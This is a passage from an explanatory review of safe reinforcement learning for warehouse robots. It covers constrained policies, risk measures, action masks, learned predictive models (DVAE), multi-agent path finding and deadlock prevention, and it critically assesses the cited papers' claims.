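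The four limits are a cap on the number of large totes on the floor, a minimum ratio of source to destination totes, and separate caps on the queues at the human and robot stations. Training is a repeated game. In each round, a "learner" finds a good policy for the current multipliers, and a "regulator" then adjusts the multipliers according to how far that policy exceeded or undershot each limit.

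In simulation, a policy that met all four limits emptied 20.52 totes per hour, compared with 9.19 for random actions and 61.81 for a policy trained without limits. The unconstrained policy reached its higher rate mainly by overloading the human stations, where it exceeded the limit by 563 on the study's scale. The limits therefore reduced throughput by about two thirds, but much of the lost throughput was probably never achievable because real people could not have kept up.

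The human-queue limit comes closer to protecting workers than anything in DMH-GYM, but it caps only the length of the queue, which can also stay short if people at the station work faster and risk strain. The simulator leaves out low-level physical detail, and the study did not measure injuries or workload per person.

The paper states that its theory guarantees the limits only on average across all the policies from the repeated game, so a single policy from the mixture may break them. It gives the example of a safe zone with danger on both sides. If one policy always strays left and another always strays right, the two appear on average to stay in the middle, although each leaves the safe zone.

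In practice, many individual policies met all four limits in each of 20 runs with different random seeds. The researchers also propose changing the constraint to count only the excess over a limit, so that one policy staying below the limit cannot offset another's violation. However, the limit for each policy still applies to an expected total, so a policy can exceed it on some days if it stays far enough below it on others.

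*Emergent Incident Response for Unmanned Warehouses with Multi-agent Systems* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates a warehouse where machines stall, shelves collapse and equipment catches fire, and a team of robots responds to these incidents. This could reduce the number of people who have to walk onto the floor to clear a jam, though the researchers justify the approach mainly on efficiency grounds.

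The responding robots must leave the other machines enough time to meet their deadlines, keep a minimum distance from them, and work with limited equipment. The distance rule is more relevant to collisions than the lateness and queue limits are. Guo and colleagues learn some of the constraints by training a neural network on incident logs from logistics companies and from simulations. The network outputs a grid marking where constraints apply, and a numerical limit on how often the robots may enter an unsafe state. A safety layer then converts the chosen actions into permitted ones.

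A learned allowance for unsafe states is an odd basis for safety, because the network may learn to permit near misses if the companies in the logs tolerated them.

On the first of three layouts, with three robots and six incidents, the full method completed 92.7% of the warehouse's normal operations and dealt with 92.9% of the incidents, compared with 48.5% and 50.3% for Safe-MADDPG, an existing constrained method. Most of the improvement seems to come from better learning, not from the constraints. Adding only the learned constraints to Safe-MADDPG raised completed operations to 59.5%. The rest of the gain came with the full method, which also rewards the robots for exploring and handles delayed rewards better. Guo and colleagues do not report how often their robots collided or broke the minimum distance, so it remains unclear whether the robots obeyed the constraints.

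### What an average can hide

Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 in 90% of episodes and 300 in the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 300 = 39, so the policy satisfies a limit of 50 on average cost even though one episode in ten has a cost six times the limit. This may be acceptable if the cost measures late parcels, but if it measures how hard robots hit things, the average hides the most serious collisions.

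Discounting can also hide late collisions. With γ = 0.97, a collision 100 steps into an episode counts for only about 5% as much as one at the start. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists an alternative that averages the cost over all steps equally. Late collisions then count as much as early ones, but low-cost episodes can still offset high-cost ones.

Designers using a CMDP don't have to limit the average cost. Gu and colleagues also describe a probabilistic limit, which requires the total cost to stay within bounds with at least a given probability. If the designer requires 95%, the policy above fails because it stays within 50 in only 90% of episodes. But this limit doesn't account for how far the remaining episodes exceed 50, so a cost of 3,000 would count the same as 300.

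Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for severity by averaging the cost over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. In the example, this average is 300, so a CVaR limit of 50 would reject the policy. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, such limits often do not fit the standard CMDP mathematics and need specialised algorithms. They also depend on bad episodes occurring in training. No risk measure could train the AGVs in DMH-GYM to operate safely around people, because the simulator contains no accidents.

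Some rules should hold at every step, not just on average. Gu and colleagues distinguish rules that a computer can check exactly from those that depend on an estimate, such as the probability of a crash in the next step. Exact rules suit a mask, which can block actions such as assigning a job to a broken vehicle, entering a closed aisle or driving into an occupied cell. Masks can also restrict movement in continuous space. In *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent may choose only from ranges of actions that keep it clear of obstacles. The paper describes the resulting models as collision-free by design, and only the baseline needs a collision penalty.

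A mask is only as good as its information. If the system lists a broken vehicle as idle, the mask lets the job through.

A mask that checks only the current state can also fail with perfect information. If it rules out only occupied cells, two robots can drive into the same empty cell at the same time. Two robots can also meet head-on in a corridor one robot wide, with more robots queued behind each. The mask then correctly forbids every move except waiting, and the robots stay stuck until someone separates them. To prevent this deadlock, the mask has to forbid the earlier move that let the second robot into the corridor, which requires a formal model of how the robots can move from there.

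## Training in a learned model instead of the real warehouse

Penalties and cost limits work only if the controller has collisions to learn from. To avoid causing those collisions in the real warehouse, researchers can train the controller in a predictive model, a simulator that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. A neural network learns how the robots move from records of warehouse operations, so engineers don't have to specify it by hand.

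Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2020), in *Towards safe reinforcement-learning in industrial grid-warehousing*, developed such a method for cube storage. They call it the Dreaming Variational Autoencoder (DVAE), because the controller trains on predicted states, or "dreams". It has four stages:

1. *Recording.* The expert system that already runs the warehouse keeps driving the robots. DVAE stores each state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.
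2. *Fitting the model.* A neural network trains on these records until its predictions come close to what really happened.
3. *Training the controller.* A second network, a deep Q-network, picks actions, and the predictive model supplies the results.
4. *Takeover.* The trained controller replaces the expert system. If the operator wishes, it goes on learning on the real floor.

The controller takes over gradually, at a pace that depends on how often it enters catastrophic states. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that it may enter such states once it acts in the real environment. They also write that safety limits are trivial to build into an expert system, but that such a system doesn't adapt. The fourth stage removes the expert system, and with it the only limits that engineers can read and check, unless somebody copies those limits into a separate safeguard.

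### How the model produces a dream

A deep Q-network estimates a value Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it moves its estimate towards a target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here s′ is the next state. Andersen and colleagues use this network because it can learn from steps that another controller chose. During training in the model, three components predict r and s′.

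The *encoder* compresses the state and action into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The encoder is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input so that a second network can rebuild it. In an example with one robot on an empty grid, two numbers are enough, and they come to represent the robot's vertical and horizontal positions.

The *temporal encoder* uses a sequence of recent embeddings to track how the floor is changing, since a single snapshot doesn't show whether a robot is speeding up or braking. Andersen and colleagues got the best results from a long short-term memory network, a standard design for sequences.

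Two *decoders* then turn the output into a predicted next state and a predicted reward. The controller chooses its next action based on the predicted state, the model predicts again, and the cycle repeats. Each prediction after the first starts from an earlier prediction, so mistakes carry forward.

A mistake in the model can cause the controller to learn to collide. For example, on the nine-cell floor from the first section, a robot might be two cells from the port with a broken robot parked in between. The expert system never drives into parked robots, so its records contain no example of what happens. The model was trained on thousands of moves into empty cells, so it may predict that the robot moves forward as usual. Driving straight on then appears to be worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, while the four-step detour is worth 3.85. The controller learns to drive straight on, and further training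 inside the model doesn't correct the error.

Andersen and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper on the previous version that a predictive model may collapse entirely in unobserved states. If the expert system is good at avoiding collisions, they are likely to be among those states. The 2020 version lets engineers add prior knowledge of catastrophic states, which would help with the parked robot if they think of that case beforehand.

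### Risk, and curiosity in reverse

DVAE has two mechanisms to make the controller cautious. One, risk-directed exploration, gives every action a risk score:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = w\,H(s,a) - (1-w)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[G]}{\max_{a} \lvert \mathbb{E}[G] \rvert}$$

G is the return, so the second term lowers the score of actions that promise a lot of reward. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. A second weight, α, then mixes the risk with the probability that the policy already gives the action:

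$$U(s,a) = \alpha\,\text{Risk}(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

With α = 0 the risk has no influence, and as α approaches 1 it decides almost everything.

Suppose a robot at a crossing can go or wait, and its policy gives each action a probability of 0.5. Going has an expected return of 5 and an entropy of 0.9, because the other vehicle may or may not stop. Waiting has an expected return of 4 and an entropy of 0.1. (Andersen and colleagues call H the entropy of the policy but write it separately for each action, so this example treats it as the unpredictability of the action's outcome.) With w = 0.3, the scores are:

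- going: 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 5/5 = −0.43
- waiting: 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 4/5 = −0.53

Waiting has the lower risk, but with α = 0.7, the formula for U gives −0.15 for going and −0.22 for waiting, so a controller that prefers higher values would go. Andersen and colleagues write that U favours safe actions, but the printed formula favours risky ones because it adds the risk instead of subtracting it. With the sign reversed, going gets 0.45 and waiting gets 0.52, so the robot waits. The error may be only a misprint, and the software may have the right sign.

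The choice of w is harder to explain. Andersen and colleagues treat a high α and a low w as the safest combination, and their most cautious setting is α = 0.99 with w = 0.01. At that setting, the score for going is about −0.98 and the score for waiting about −0.79, so going counts as the less risky action. Entropy has almost no weight, and "risk" means little more than a low expected return. The robot then avoids a collision only if the predicted reward already penalizes the collision heavily enough, which is the same problem that penalties have.

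The other mechanism is based on curiosity. In ordinary RL, a curiosity bonus pays the learner for reaching states that its model predicts badly, so that it explores. DVAE reverses this and steers the controller towards states that the model predicts well. The measure is half the squared distance between the predicted features of the next state and the real ones:

$$Cu = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \hat{M}(s_{t+1}) - M(s_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert^2$$

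Andersen and colleagues multiply this error by α and, according to the text, deduct it from U, although the printed formula again has a plus sign. Say the model has predicted the results of going with an error of 0.18 and the results of waiting with an error of 0.02. The corrected values then fall to about 0.33 for going and 0.51 for waiting, which gives the robot a stronger reason to wait. The prediction error is also the only constraint in DVAE's constrained MDP, so the method has no separate limit on collisions.

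Caution in unfamiliar states is sensible, but how unfamiliar a state is doesn't measure how dangerous it is. An empty corner that the expert system seldom visits would look risky, and a busy crossing with frequent near misses would look safe once the model had seen enough of them.

The formula also needs the real next state, which is available only after someone has taken the action. It therefore can't measure the prediction error for an untried action, or for any step simulated inside the learned model. One alternative is to train several models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Andersen and colleagues describe an earlier method that trains such a group of networks, Probabilistic Ensembles with Trajectory Sampling, but DVAE uses a single predictive model.

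### Treating every unchosen action as unsafe

The expert system takes one action at a time, so its records show only the result of that action. Andersen and colleagues assume that every action it did not choose is unsafe. If the system later returns to the same state and takes one of those actions, that action is relabelled as safe. This lets DVAE gradually build a map of safe and unsafe behaviour without disturbing the warehouse.

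This errs on the side of caution, but it can rule out good routes. The nine-cell floor has six equally short routes from one corner to the opposite one. If the expert system always takes the same one, the map marks the turn-off to each of the other five as unsafe. A controller that strictly obeyed the map could only copy the expert system, even though it was trained to do better.

The assumption also lets dangerous actions count as safe, because it treats whatever the expert system did as safe. The AGV that pinned a woman between two pallets in 2019 was following its program when it set the pallet down, so a map built from that program's choices would have labelled the move safe.

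The labels can improve when the same state comes back, which happens often on a small floor with one robot. With a hundred robots, the same arrangement will practically never occur twice, so a neural network has to guess the labels from similar states. Those guesses can be wrong, because two states can look nearly identical even when a robot blocks the way in only one of them.

A different approach, which Andersen and colleagues credit to Berkenkamp and co-workers, starts from a small region of states known to be safe and keeps the controller inside it. The region grows as careful exploration succeeds and shrinks if the controller drifts towards catastrophe. This restricts where the learner can go on the real system, whereas DVAE mostly adjusts how attractive each action looks.

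### A simulated floor full of taxis

Andersen and colleagues ran their warehouse tests in ASRS-Lab, a simulator named after automated storage and retrieval systems. It closely resembles Deep Warehouse, the simulator from their 2019 paper. ASRS-Lab can represent warehouses with shuttles or aisles, but the 2020 experiments used a top-down view of a cube-storage grid.

Each robot, called a taxi, starts at an arbitrary position and receives an order to fetch goods from a target cell. It earns a reward for reaching the cell, then gets a delivery task and earns a larger reward for completing it. In the simpler mode, the taxi can raise or lower its thrust and move in eight directions. In the continuous mode, each of these controls can take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the task considerably harder to learn.

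Many other taxis share the simulated floor, so every action carries a significant risk of hitting one of them or the edge of the grid. The simulation therefore covers robot-to-robot collisions and damage to the structure. It has no maintenance workers, and its description doesn't include falling loads or fires.

The paper claims that ASRS-Lab can model real warehouses accurately, but it reports comparing the simulator with a real system only on speed, measured by how many actions a taxi performs in a given time. The 2019 paper reported that the simulator was 1,000 times faster on one processor core. That speed is useful for research, but it is no evidence that simulated taxis brake, slip or collide as real ones do.

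### How quickly the predictions go wrong

To test the predictive model, Andersen and colleagues let it predict further and further ahead without new observations and counted the wrong pixels in the predicted picture. They report the error as the side of a square, so an error of 32 means 32 × 32 wrong pixels. The results for three sizes of warehouse floor were:

| Floor | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | 100 steps |
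|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 11 | 0.34 | 2.08 | 7.47 | 14.91 | 25.10 |
| 21 × 21 | 0.36 | 1.91 | 7.53 | 16.62 | 28.75 |
| 41 × 41 | 0.43 | 2.98 | 10.50 | 25.06 | 43.02 |

Andersen and colleagues call this growth exponential, but the errors they report don't fit that description. Exponential growth would multiply the error by the same factor every 25 steps. On the smallest floor, the error grew 3.6-fold from step 25 to step 50, 2.0-fold over the next 25 steps and 1.7-fold over the last 25. If it had kept growing 3.6-fold every 25 steps, it would have reached nearly 18,000 at step 100.

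A power law fits much better. Under a power law, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the error by about the same factor. On the smallest floor, going from 25 to 50 steps multiplied it by 3.6, and going from 50 to 100 steps by 3.4. Over the whole range, a horizon ten times as long gave an error 74 times as large on the smallest floor and 100 times as large on the largest one. The error therefore grew roughly with the square of the horizon. (The count of wrong pixels grew roughly with the fourth power, which is still a power law.)

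Quadratic error growth makes the model more usable than the paper suggests. When error grows exponentially, even a very accurate model soon becomes useless, and halving the error at each step adds only a few more usable steps. With quadratic growth, halving the error at every horizon lets the model predict about 40% further before it reaches the same total error.

Other environments were harder to predict, with the error at 100 steps reaching 110 in the Atari game Breakout and 135 in BeamRider. For the strategy game Deep RTS, the paper's text gives 284 and its table gives 256. Andersen and colleagues write that every pixel was wrong by then, which made the predictions hard to use for training. They recommend predicting fewer steps ahead in such cases, although training can then no longer take place entirely in the model. In 2019 they had found that shorter runs in the model produced better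 controllers but required more data.

Pixel error is also a poor guide to safety, because a smudge over an empty corner can add as much error as a robot in the wrong cell. The paper doesn't give the size of the warehouse pictures. If they were 256 pixels wide, the error of 25.10 on the smallest floor would mean about 630 wrong pixels. That is under 1% of the picture but a little more than the area of one cell, which is enough for the model to have put a robot in the wrong cell.

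Theory could in principle connect model error with real performance. Andersen and colleagues cite a result by Janner and co-workers:

$$J(\pi) \ge \hat{J}(\pi) - C$$

J is the return in the real environment, Ĵ is the return in the model, and C covers the model's errors. To make a safety claim, a designer would need the same kind of bound for collisions. If a controller collided once in 10,000 trips in the model and the error allowance was 0.01, the bound would permit up to about one collision in 99 trips on the real floor. Andersen and colleagues do not calculate C for any warehouse. They also state that DVAE has no proof of convergence, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

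### Fewer failures, but against which alternative?

Andersen and colleagues compared DVAE with two standard RL methods that did not use a predictive model, a deep Q-network (DQN) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). They averaged results over 100 trials of 1,000 episodes in each environment. They counted a failure whenever the learner received a negative reward during training, reasoning that catastrophic states gave negative rewards.

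DVAE failed less often in most environments, and its failures fell consistently as α rose and w fell. The settings were α = 0.5 with w = 0.5, α = 0.7 with w = 0.3, and α = 0.99 with w = 0.01. The safer settings learned more slowly or got stuck on mediocre strategies. The combination that Andersen and colleagues call safest failed least in their tests, whatever the printed formulas imply. They report the results as curves, without a table of failure rates.

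Counting negative rewards treats all failures alike. A taxi that brushes the edge of the grid adds as much to the count as one that hits another taxi at full thrust. The count also omits any hazard to which the reward designer did not assign a negative reward.

The choice of baselines also favours DVAE. DQN and PPO learned by trial and error from scratch, while DVAE had a predictive model trained on the records of an expert system. Any method that starts from competent behaviour should crash less in its first thousand episodes. A fairer baseline would have been a network trained only to imitate the expert system, with no training in a learned model. The comparison also omits the expert system, which DVAE would replace. The experiments therefore support the claim that pretraining prevents many failures during learning, but they don't show that the finished controller would be as safe as the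 expert system, or any faster.

In a separate test on five environments, including the largest warehouse floor, DVAE collected about as much reward as DQN and PPO over a million steps, averaged across 100 runs. DVAE had first trained in the model for 2 million steps, in runs of 40 steps. At 40 steps, the prediction error on the largest floor is between the 2.98 measured at 25 steps and the 10.50 measured at 50.

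The paper equates those 2 million steps with 50,000 in the real environment and infers a far lower risk of failure. The 50,000 figure seems to count one real state at the start of each 40-step run. It probably leaves out the expert system's records, which the predictive model needed first. At one decision per second, 50,000 steps take about 14 hours and 2 million take 23 days, so the reduction in real operating time is large either way.

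The safety of those 50,000 steps depends on whether the expert system or the learner takes them, and the paper's descriptions differ. In the algorithm as listed, each starting state comes from the expert system's records, and the learner never controls a robot. Elsewhere, the paper says the learner first goes to the real environment to produce the starting state. In that case, a poorly trained controller would make up to 50,000 moves in a working warehouse, and the isolation meant to make training safe would be incomplete.

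Training was not always stable. In Deep Line Wars, another strategy game, learning diverged with α = 0.7 and α = 0.5, and Andersen and colleagues stopped those runs before a million steps. In Deep RTS, DVAE did not always learn a good policy, and they attribute this to a reward that failed to represent the goal. They describe DVAE as less stable than methods without a model and say that it needs extensive tuning for each problem. This is a problem for a safety method, because someone has to find the right settings before the wrong ones can cause harm in a real warehouse.

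None of these experiments involved a physical warehouse or people. The "real environment" was a simulator or a game, and the expert systems were programs that Andersen and colleagues had written for the tests. A learned model can probably match a simulator with fixed rules more easily than it can match a real warehouse, where wheels wear down and sensors get dirty.

### The sequel and the dissertation

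The same group continued the work in a conference paper, Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2020), *Safer Reinforcement Learning for Agents in Industrial Grid-Warehousing*. Its Safer Dreaming Variational Autoencoder adds external knowledge to the constraint and the risk-directed exploration. This addresses the right weakness, because a model can't learn much about crashing from records of an expert system that rarely crashes. According to the abstract, the method performed comparably to model-free algorithms, with a substantially lower risk of entering catastrophic states.

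Per-Arne Andersen then brought this research together in a doctoral thesis, which he was due to defend on 29 April 2022. It presents four algorithms for model-based RL, two of them meant to improve safety during learning, according to the University of Agder's *Advances in Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Strategy Games* (2022). The full title of the thesis adds "and Industry Applications". Strategy games had been among the test environments throughout. They are convenient because they have many moving units and crashes do no real damage.

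### Carnegie Mellon's warehouse robots

A Carnegie Mellon University group led by Ding Zhao and Martial Hebert has worked on robots that drive among people and other vehicles. The university's *Robots Can Learn To Safely Navigate Warehouses* describes three of the group's methods. MAPPER learns to plan routes from what each robot can observe nearby, and the other two deal directly with safety.

Robust Cross-Entropy (RCE) is a form of constrained model-based RL. A cross-entropy planner uses a predictive model to choose the robot's actions. It might generate 400 random sequences of the next ten actions, predict the result of each, and keep the best 40. It then generates new sequences similar to those 40 and repeats the process a few times. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Constraints are easy to add because the planner can reject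 sequences that the model predicts will violate them.

A DVAE controller learns its behaviour from long simulated rollouts and may keep that behaviour after the warehouse floor has changed. A cross-entropy planner starts again from a real observation at every step, so its errors build up only over a short horizon. In DVAE's figures for the smallest floor, the error at 10 steps was about a seventieth of the error at 100 steps. However, a robot using such a planner has to plan while it moves, and its safety depends on the model throughout operation.

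The Carnegie Mellon group tested RCE in Safety Gym, a set of virtual environments for measuring whether RL agents respect safety constraints while they train. The group reports far fewer constraint violations than with the best existing methods, and says RCE needed several orders of magnitude less data than constrained methods that don't use a model. Both results are encouraging, since less trial and error means fewer chances to crash. However, Carnegie Mellon gives no violation counts, and the number remaining could still be too high. For example, cutting violations from 1,000 to 100 would be a great improvement in a simulator, but 100 violations would still be unacceptable near people.

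The other safety method, Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning (CASRL), is designed for conditions that change during operation, such as moving people and robots, inaccurate sensors, broken parts and rubbish on the floor. CASRL is a meta-learning method: the robot practises adapting to many conditions so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. It uses the last few seconds or minutes of sensor data to infer what has changed, then updates its policy.

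Adapting the model to new data should suit lasting changes, such as a worn wheel or a slippery patch of floor. But when a person steps out from behind a rack, the robot has to stop before it has gathered enough data to adapt, because at 1.5 metres per second it covers three metres in two seconds.

The university says CASRL guarantees safety with high probability, but its account omits the probability and the assumptions behind it. If the probability were 99.9% per trip, a fleet making 10,000 trips a day could still have ten safety violations daily.

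The group also has a physical robot, whose software performed well in path-planning experiments at Mill 19, the university's manufacturing research site in Pittsburgh. Zhao and his students demonstrated the robot to five visiting Pennsylvania state legislators in November 2021. DVAE, by contrast, was tested only in simulation. But the account doesn't specify which of the three methods the robot was running or how often it came too close to anything, and it doesn't describe a test in which people walked into the robot's path. The demonstration is therefore evidence that the robot can find its way around a building, but not that it can do so safely among workers.

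## Learned routes and learned priorities for robot fleets

Researchers usually set multi-agent path finding (MAPF), the routing problem from the first section, on a grid where time runs in equal steps. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits, and it has to get from its start to its goal. If $x_i(t)$ is the cell of robot $i$ at step $t$, valid routes avoid the obstacles and two kinds of conflict:

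- *Same cell:* $x_i(t) = x_j(t)$.
- *Swap:* $x_i(t+1) = x_j(t)$ and $x_j(t+1) = x_i(t)$. Two neighbouring robots trade places. They are never in the same cell at the end of a step, but they would have to drive through each other.

In lifelong multi-agent path finding (MAPF), the form that fits a warehouse, each robot gets a new goal as soon as it reaches the old one, and the aim is to maximize throughput. Researchers have used RL either to teach each robot its own moves or to train a network that only ranks the robots by priority, while a conventional planner computes the routes.

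### PRIMAL2: each robot picks its own moves

*PRIMAL* (2018) trained robots to find their way using only local information, and included a run on physical robots in a factory mock-up. The method did badly on crowded floors with long corridors. *PRIMAL2* (Damani, Luo and colleagues, 2020) redesigned it for those floors and for lifelong multi-agent path finding (MAPF), in which robots get a new destination each time they reach one.

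A PRIMAL2 robot receives an 11 × 11 map of its surroundings. The map shows obstacles, nearby robots and their goals, and the distance from each free cell to the robot's own goal. It also shows where the neighbours would be over the next three steps if each took its shortest path. Extra layers mark the ends of nearby corridors and indicate when another robot is about to come out of one.

About half the training episodes imitate a central planner, and the rest use RL. With this training alone, the robots learned to head straight for their goals and ignore other robots, so Damani and colleagues added traffic rules. A robot must not enter a narrow corridor while another is coming the other way, and it must not turn round inside one unless there is a deadlock. During training, the software prevents robots from choosing invalid moves, which are those that break these rules or run into an obstacle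 or an occupied cell. A separate training signal teaches the network to recognise invalid moves itself, and by the end of training more than 99.5% of its choices are valid.

Although 99.5% is a good result for a network, it is too low for a safety mechanism. A fleet of 100 robots would still pick an invalid move about once every two steps, so the mask would have to stay in place after training.

The mask can't stop two robots from choosing the same empty cell, so PRIMAL2 deducts 2 from the reward for such collisions. It also deducts 0.3 for each time step a robot spends away from its goal. If waiting one step would avoid the risk, a perfectly trained robot should therefore wait only when the chance of a collision is above 0.3 / 2, or 15%. Damani and colleagues report success rates, path lengths and throughput, but not how often robots collided.

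PRIMAL2 was tested only in simulation. On a public warehouse map with 128 to 512 robots, it completed 1.49 tasks per step, compared with 1.95 for a conventional planner that looks a few steps ahead. With 1,024 to 2,048 robots, the planner exceeded its limit of 60 seconds per plan, while PRIMAL2 completed 3.36 tasks per step. In a separate test where each robot had a single goal, a few robots often got stuck driving in loops. Paths were also 75 to 125% longer than a central planner's with 64 to 256 robots.

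So PRIMAL2's advantage is speed of decision in very large fleets. Its latest successor, *PRIMAL3* (2026), makes use of a search-based planner, LaCAM3.

### PRIMAL2 on AutoStore grids

Djupesland (2023) adapted PRIMAL2 to cube storage in *Reinforcement Learning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Pathfinding in AutoStore system*, a master's thesis at the University of Bergen. Unlike the floor PRIMAL2 was built for, this one has few blocked cells, sparse robots, and no corridors, so the corridor rules don't apply. Robots also spend time changing speed, switching between the two driving directions, and lifting or lowering bins. Djupesland changed what the robots observe and which actions they can take, and converted historical records from several AutoStore customers into a grid simulation for training.

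According to the abstract, the trained model completes tasks efficiently and works across different fleet densities and layouts. The abstract doesn't give a success rate or a collision count, or describe what happens when two robots choose the same cell. "Safe Reinforcement Learning" is one of the thesis's keywords, but the abstract describes no safety mechanism. The customer records make the traffic more realistic than random tasks would, but the result is still not a test on real robots.

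The amount of redesign suggests that the approach needs careful adaptation to each use case. Müller (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a dissertation on using multi-agent RL against deadlocks among AMRs.

### A network that only ranks the robots

Zheng and colleagues, from MIT and Symbotic, build on prioritised planning. The planner computes a path for the top-ranked robot as if it were alone, then routes the second robot around that path, the third around both, and so on. This is fast, but a bad ranking can leave robots near the bottom with no path. With 120 robots there are about 10^199 possible rankings.

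Their method repeats the following cycle:

1. The network receives every robot's shortest path to its upcoming goals, computed as if the other robots were absent. Overlapping paths indicate where traffic will build up.
2. The network picks robots one at a time until it has ranked them all. In the main tests it produces five rankings.
3. The planner tries each ranking over the next 20 steps. The software keeps the one with the shortest paths, with a heavy penalty for every robot left without a path.
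4. If some robots still have no path, a repair step makes robots wait wherever two of them would conflict.
5. The robots carry out the first five steps, and the cycle starts again.

The reward penalises the distance still to travel, robots that are about to stand still for five steps, and robots without a path. It has no term for collisions, because the planner and the repair step prevent them under the simulator's rules, whatever ranking the network produces. A badly trained network could still bring this warehouse to a halt.

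The table gives completed tasks per robot over 800 simulated steps. "Random" is the same planner with five random rankings. The last column is the share of planning steps in which the best of the five learned rankings still left conflicts to repair.

| Floor and fleet | Random | Learned | Best other planner | Needed repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-style, 80 robots | 30.85 | 31.80 | 29.70 | 7.8% |
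| Amazon-style, 100 | 25.92 | 28.84 | 26.60 | 28% |
| Amazon-style, 120 | 21.74 | 25.56 | 23.59 | 60% |
| Symbotic-style, 80 | 16.51 | 18.38 | 20.83 | 34% |
| Symbotic-style, 100 | 11.39 | 15.38 | 14.04 | 84% |
| Symbotic-style, 120 | 8.21 | 11.31 | 10.05 | 97% |

On the most crowded floor, the plan almost always contained conflicts before the repair step. Repair keeps robots from colliding, but it can make them wait indefinitely, for example when four robots stand in a ring and each wants the next one's cell. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say such deadlocks were uncommon in their tests.

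The widely quoted 25% is an average gain over random rankings, including tests with only one ranking per step. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* also describes it as a gain over "traditional algorithms", which the paper's figures don't support. The learned ranking was also tested against four other planners: two that search over conflicts or priorities, one that decides a single step at a time, and WPPL, which won a 2023 robot fleet competition. It was 7 to 13% better than the best of them in five of the six settings and 12% worse in the sixth. When each method used its own best fleet size and planning window, the learned ranking beat the runner-up by 6% on the Amazon-style floor and 4% on the Symbotic-style one. Han Zheng, the lead author, told MIT News that even 2 or 3% matters in a giant warehouse, so the smaller gains may still be worthwhile.

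Zheng and colleagues did not include PRIMAL2 or other methods that learn the whole route among their baselines, because such methods have had mixed results against search. There is therefore no direct comparison of learned routes with learned priorities.

Part of the improvement comes from robots backing away from their own goals. When a jam forms at the mouth of an aisle, the network tends to give high priority to robots deep inside it. Robots at the edge then have to plan around them and may reverse to let them out. In one run, random rankings caused a jam, which cleared after the researchers switched to the learned rankings.

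The network also beat random rankings on four layouts it had not trained on: one with longer aisles, one with shorter aisles, and two with rearranged inbound and outbound stations. However, all four were variants of one Symbotic-style map with the same outer dimensions, and the network can't handle a map of another size without retraining.

According to MIT News, the system is "still far away from real-world deployment". Symbotic, which helped fund the research, already runs fleets of more than 1,500 robots at large sites. Its chief technology officer, Kuffner, writes in *The Bottleneck for Dense Storage Isn’t Robot Performance. It’s the Traffic* that the production system derives priorities from delivery deadlines and replans about every five seconds. He doesn't claim that it uses the learned rankings.

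### One late robot

A planner can guarantee that no two robots will meet only if every robot's position is known, every robot completes each move on time, and nothing outside the plan is on the grid. The guarantee may also be short-lived. Li, Tinka and colleagues (2020), in *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses*, plan for up to 1,000 simulated robots by resolving collisions only within a fixed time window, so the fleet needs a new plan before the window ends.

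Consider three robots at a crossing. A is heading east, and B is heading north with C right behind it. This plan is valid:

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one cell west of the crossing | two cells south | three cells south |
| 1 | in the crossing | one cell south | two cells south |
| 2 | one cell east | in the crossing | one cell south |

Now A's wheel slips and it loses one step, so it enters the crossing at step 2, when B is due there. If B detects A and stops one cell south, C, still following the timetable, drives into B. A system that replans every five steps won't produce a new plan until step 5.

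Designers can leave slack in the schedule, for example by keeping the crossing empty for one step between robots A and B. A one-step delay then does no harm, but a two-step delay still does. Designers can also fix the order instead of the times, so that B enters only after A has reported leaving. If A is late, B waits, and if A has broken down, B waits until someone removes A. Zheng and colleagues list random delays as future work.

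A PRIMAL2 robot chooses each move from its latest observation, so it can take a neighbour's delay into account. This makes it more adaptable than a robot following a fixed plan, but it isn't guaranteed to choose well.

A person on the grid violates the planner's assumptions more seriously. If the planner has no record of a maintenance worker, it may route a robot through the worker's position, and only the robot's own sensors and brakes can prevent a collision. Each emergency stop delays that robot and can invalidate the plan for the others.

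### Reserving a way out

Conventional planning, which involves no learning, can also prevent deadlock. Hirayama, Yoshida and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Haven Selection for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Constrained Warehouses*, study floors with dead ends and aisles one robot wide. They build on their earlier planner, SHARP, which gives every robot a "haven", a waiting cell that other robots must treat as blocked.

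Before a robot accepts a task, SHARP has to find a path from the robot's current position to the pickup, then to the delivery point, and back to its haven. The path must not conflict with anything other robots have reserved. If no such path exists, the robot doesn't take the task yet.

If one robot is delivering in a dead end and a second gets a task there, the second can't plan to meet the first head-on in the aisle, because the first robot's way out is already reserved. The second has to arrive later or leave the task for now. Each robot always has a reserved path to a place where it blocks nobody. In the worst case, no robot can accept a new task, and they all finish their current paths and park. The aisles are then empty, and any robot can take the next task.

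The successor, A♯, lets a robot retreat to a free haven near its delivery point instead of returning to its original haven. For safety, a robot can't claim a haven that another robot owns or has reserved a path through. The robot's old haven stays blocked until the robot has physically left, so that no other robot plans a path through an occupied cell.

Hirayama and colleagues prove that A♯ delivers every task in any finite list. The proof requires that the task area stays connected when all the havens are blocked, that every haven borders this area, and that no task starts or ends in a haven. With an endless stream of tasks, a remote one could in principle wait for as long as closer ones keep arriving, because each robot considers the task with the nearest pickup point.

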